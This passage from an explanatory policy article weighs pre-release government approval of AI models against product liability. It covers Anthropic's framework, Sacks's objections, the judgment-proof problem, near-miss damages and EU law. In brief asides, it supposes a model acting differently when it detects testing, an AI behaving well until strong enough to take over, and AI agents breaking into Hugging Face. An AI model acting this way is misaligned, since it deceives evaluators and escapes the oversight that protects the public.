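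The argument that approval hurts startups more than large companies depends on fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue on them. A startup with $10 million in annual sales would spend half.

Amodei answered that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most capable models. This would answer the charge about startups if the exemptions work.

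### What Anthropic proposed in June

Anthropic (2026) published its detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside Amodei's June essay. The rules would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). These developers would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

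The companies that met both conditions would test their models for dangers involving biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. They would publish a risk report every six months, tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days, and let an independent evaluator publish a review of the report.

The framework lists several ways the government could block a model but does not choose among them. In the main one, an agency could fine a company or forbid it to deploy more models until it had fixed the problem. The agency could do this if the company skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first.

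"DMV" is a poor description of the framework, because a company that had done its tests and published its reports would not have to wait for an official to approve each release. But Sacks didn't invent the idea of an inspection before release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, and that agency must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

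Sacks's claim that the labs want approval to replace product liability is wrong about this proposal. The framework says that compliance "should not itself confer immunity" under state law, and it would still let people bring ordinary claims in state courts. OpenAI gave Sacks better grounds for suspicion in April 2026, when it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for some mass-casualty disasters if they had published safety reports and had not been reckless. Anthropic opposed the bill.

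### Would startups have to comply?

Sacks returned to the subject of startups on 17 October, the day after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he said that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

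He is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer much computation for a training run. A rented Nvidia H100 chip costs very roughly $2 an hour and does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of this size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Many startups can raise that much. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

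The financial condition protects startups in the June framework. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of it on the $5 million of paperwork, and most startups never reach that revenue. Andreessen Horowitz's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* argues that many of the thresholds in AI bills fail to exempt small developers. The firm invests in startups and has a strong incentive to look for flaws in such rules, but Anthropic's framework already includes the kind of threshold it recommends.

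Sacks could still object that an agency would review the criteria every year and might lower them. The framework also doesn't specify whether a company that adapts somebody else's large model has "developed" it, which matters to the many firms that build on open-weight models. And the draft bill may be broader than the framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces comments in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the bill a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the bill left out the financial condition, or imposed some duties on everyone above the computing threshold as SB 53 does, Sacks's complaint would be fair.

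Hashim had the opposite complaint, that the bill arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

### The November proposals

On 30 November, when he announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, Amodei went much further. He proposed a law that would make companies assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. It would also slow frontier development overall and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the proposals might have a better chance once Democrats control Congress in January, though Trump remains hostile. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

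According to The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), regulators could stop a company from developing a model, or even using it internally, if the company had not met the safety standard for the model's level of capability. They wouldn't have to show that the danger was imminent. Sacks's August description fits this plan much better than the framework he was attacking at the time.

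The Patriot Post asks why the government would be better at judging safety than the people who build the models. Amodei admits that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside them. Drug regulators face a similar problem, since doctors have used many drugs for years before anyone knew how they worked. The regulators deal with it by making companies run trials. Unlike a drug, though, a model might recognize that it is being tested and behave better, in which case a regulator might approve something dangerous and give everyone false confidence. A company's own tests have the same weakness, so it is a reason to be cautious about all testing and hardly a reason to leave the decision to the company.

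### Industries that live with safety rules

Kahn replied to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under regulation. He repeated computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop must follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn also thought most people were glad that the real DMV licenses drivers, and that rules for safe food and cars were worthwhile even though big companies can handle the paperwork more easily.

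His examples are good evidence that safety rules don't have to ruin an industry, but weaker evidence about the effects of requiring approval for each new product. A restaurant needs a permit to open, but it doesn't need approval for each new dish. American carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal safety standards, and the safety regulator can order a recall if a model doesn't.

The approval process for passenger jets and new drugs is much closer to what Sacks fears. Both industries are profitable, but a new drug often takes a decade to reach patients, which is a very long time in AI. Approval doesn't guarantee safety either. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and 346 people died in two crashes. But Boeing was also liable for those deaths, so the crashes count equally against relying on liability alone.

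Kahn pointed out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. That weakens the claim that China accepts no constraints, but labeling a picture is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

### How liability deters

Liability makes a company pay for the costs it imposes on outsiders, which economists call externalities. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so a company liable for the damage gains by spending up to $100 million to remove the flaw. It will do this even if no official knows about the flaw, which is an advantage over approval because the company usually knows its model best.

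Talking Points Memo calls Sacks one of "the evil guys" but agrees that liability is a key issue. It says the last quarter century of Big Tech has largely been a story of externalities that nobody properly accounted for. Some people who oppose building superintelligence also accept liability for smaller harms. One of them told Canadian members of parliament that existing law should deal with current harms "by applying liability", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

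Too much liability would also be a problem. In *AI #138 Part 2*, Mowshowitz considers a rule under which people could sue whenever a chatbot's advice led to a bad outcome, and thinks chatbots probably couldn't survive it. Under such a rule, a company would pay for all the harm but collect only a small part of the benefit to its users. Someone who opposes government approval because it would slow AI down should be wary of this kind of liability too.

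### A firm that can't pay

Liability deters too little when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payout is at most $1 billion.

A $10 billion safety measure that removed the risk would benefit society by five times its cost but save the firm only a tenth of that cost. A firm that cared only about money would therefore release the model without the measure, even under a liability law with no delays or mistakes. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of disaster at the same 1 in 1,000 chance.

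| Harm if the model goes wrong | Expected harm | Most the firm can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $50 trillion | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Extinction | More than any sum of money | Nothing |

A person or company is "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay what a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that judgment-proof parties will take too little care. The usual example is a small trucking firm with one old truck, but even a trillion-dollar company can be judgment-proof if it could do more harm than it can pay for.

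The threat of losing customers, which Sacks also relies on to discipline firms, doesn't fill the gap. A firm can't lose more than its whole value, so the $1 billion limit already covers lawsuits and lost business combined.

After extinction there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case, so the expected payout would be zero, however large the damages allowed by law. The people running the company may well be careful because they would die too, but that incentive would not come from product liability.

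Sacks could answer that near-term extinction is too unlikely to design a law around, but the problem also arises with much smaller disasters. The attack that Amodei feared within a year could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, enough to bankrupt most AI companies except the very largest.

### Making companies pay for near misses

The best fix comes from law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, so Weil proposes that courts award them earlier. If a model did modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. The victim would not have to show that the company was malicious or reckless.

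In the example, the law doesn't make the firm pay for $49 billion of the expected harm. Suppose the release has a 50 percent chance of causing a near miss with the same cause as the disaster. Punitive damages of $98 billion for each near miss would cover that amount, because half of 98 is 49. The firm could afford that, and it would now want to buy the $10 billion safety measure. If the chance of a near miss were only 4 percent, the award would have to be more than $1.2 trillion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. So the proposal works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over might give no warning.

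American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for actual harm. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, the award would rarely exceed $90 million, about a thousandth of what the example requires. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. After an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which is the sort Weil has in mind, jurors who agreed with Drake Thomas about the risk would award far more than jurors who agreed with Sacks.

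Weil would also require developers to carry insurance for harm beyond what they could pay. An insurer that stood to lose billions would inspect a model closely and charge careless labs more. But the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, had less than $1 trillion of combined capital in 2025, so they couldn't cover a $50 trillion loss either. Several American insurers asked regulators that year to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

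Compulsory insurance might also recreate the queue that Sacks wants to avoid. If a lab can't release a model without insurance, and no insurer will cover the model until it has tested it, the lab has to wait for an insurer's approval instead of the government's. Sacks might still prefer this, since insurers compete with each other and have no power to censor anyone.

### Whether AI is a product in American law

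American product liability law comes mainly from state courts. In many cases an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, not that the maker was careless, which lawyers call strict liability. But a victim who challenges a product's design often has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. This is difficult when the maker can't fully explain why an AI model acted as it did.

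Courts developed these rules for physical objects and have long treated ideas differently. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. The court held that the information in the book was not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. A chatbot that gives the same bad advice is partly like the book and partly like a machine.

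A mother sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. The company and the families in this and several similar cases agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide her claims.

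In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented, partly because OpenAI had warned users that the system makes mistakes. But in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over the harm their apps had done to a young user. That case was about social media, but it will encourage people to sue over the way companies design software.

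Since January 2026 California has also barred defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI acted autonomously, which matters for agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. But a victim of an AI cyberattack would still have serious difficulty recovering financial losses, because product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property. A shop that lost a week's sales when an attack shut down its bank might have no claim. Much of the damage Amodei fears from a botnet would be financial loss like this.

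Product liability law for AI barely exists yet, so the approval process that Sacks says would supersede it would have little to replace. Courts can build up the law case by case, as they did for cars, but that took decades.

### Europe has both

The European Union will soon have a clearer rule. Constantin reports that a directive will apply strict product liability to standalone software, including AI systems, put on the market from 9 December 2026. A court will be able to order a company to hand over evidence, and to presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. European plaintiffs will therefore avoid one of the biggest obstacles that American plaintiffs face.

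The directive has gaps too. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use other laws. In most countries, a maker can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, and AI companies would often have a good chance of showing this. The directive does not address the judgment-proof problem either.

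Constantin presents the directive as the same choice Sacks made, liability instead of approval. That is only half right, because the EU also has safety rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. Developers don't need approval before release, but the European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it has no exemption for companies with low revenue. Sacks's complaint about startups therefore applies more to the AI Act than to Anthropic's framework.

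### What Sacks has done about liability

Someone who wants liability to replace government approval should want strong liability laws. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Sacks does not appear to have endorsed it or any other bill that would make it easier to sue AI companies.

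While Sacks was czar, the White House favored limits on developers' liability. Trump's executive order of December 2025 told him and Kratsios to draft a federal framework for Congress. In March 2026 the White House recommended barring states from penalizing a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law. It also warned Congress against open-ended liability in rules to protect children. There are decent arguments for both positions, and a knife maker doesn't usually pay for a stabbing. But if a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer could argue that somebody else had broken the law, which would weaken liability in one of the cases where it is most needed.

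Sacks may believe existing law is already strong enough, as his agreement with Khan suggests. The transparency and audit standards he mentioned to Bloomberg would strengthen liability more than anything else he has supported. An injured person often struggles to prove what a company knew about its product, and published test results would provide initial evidence.
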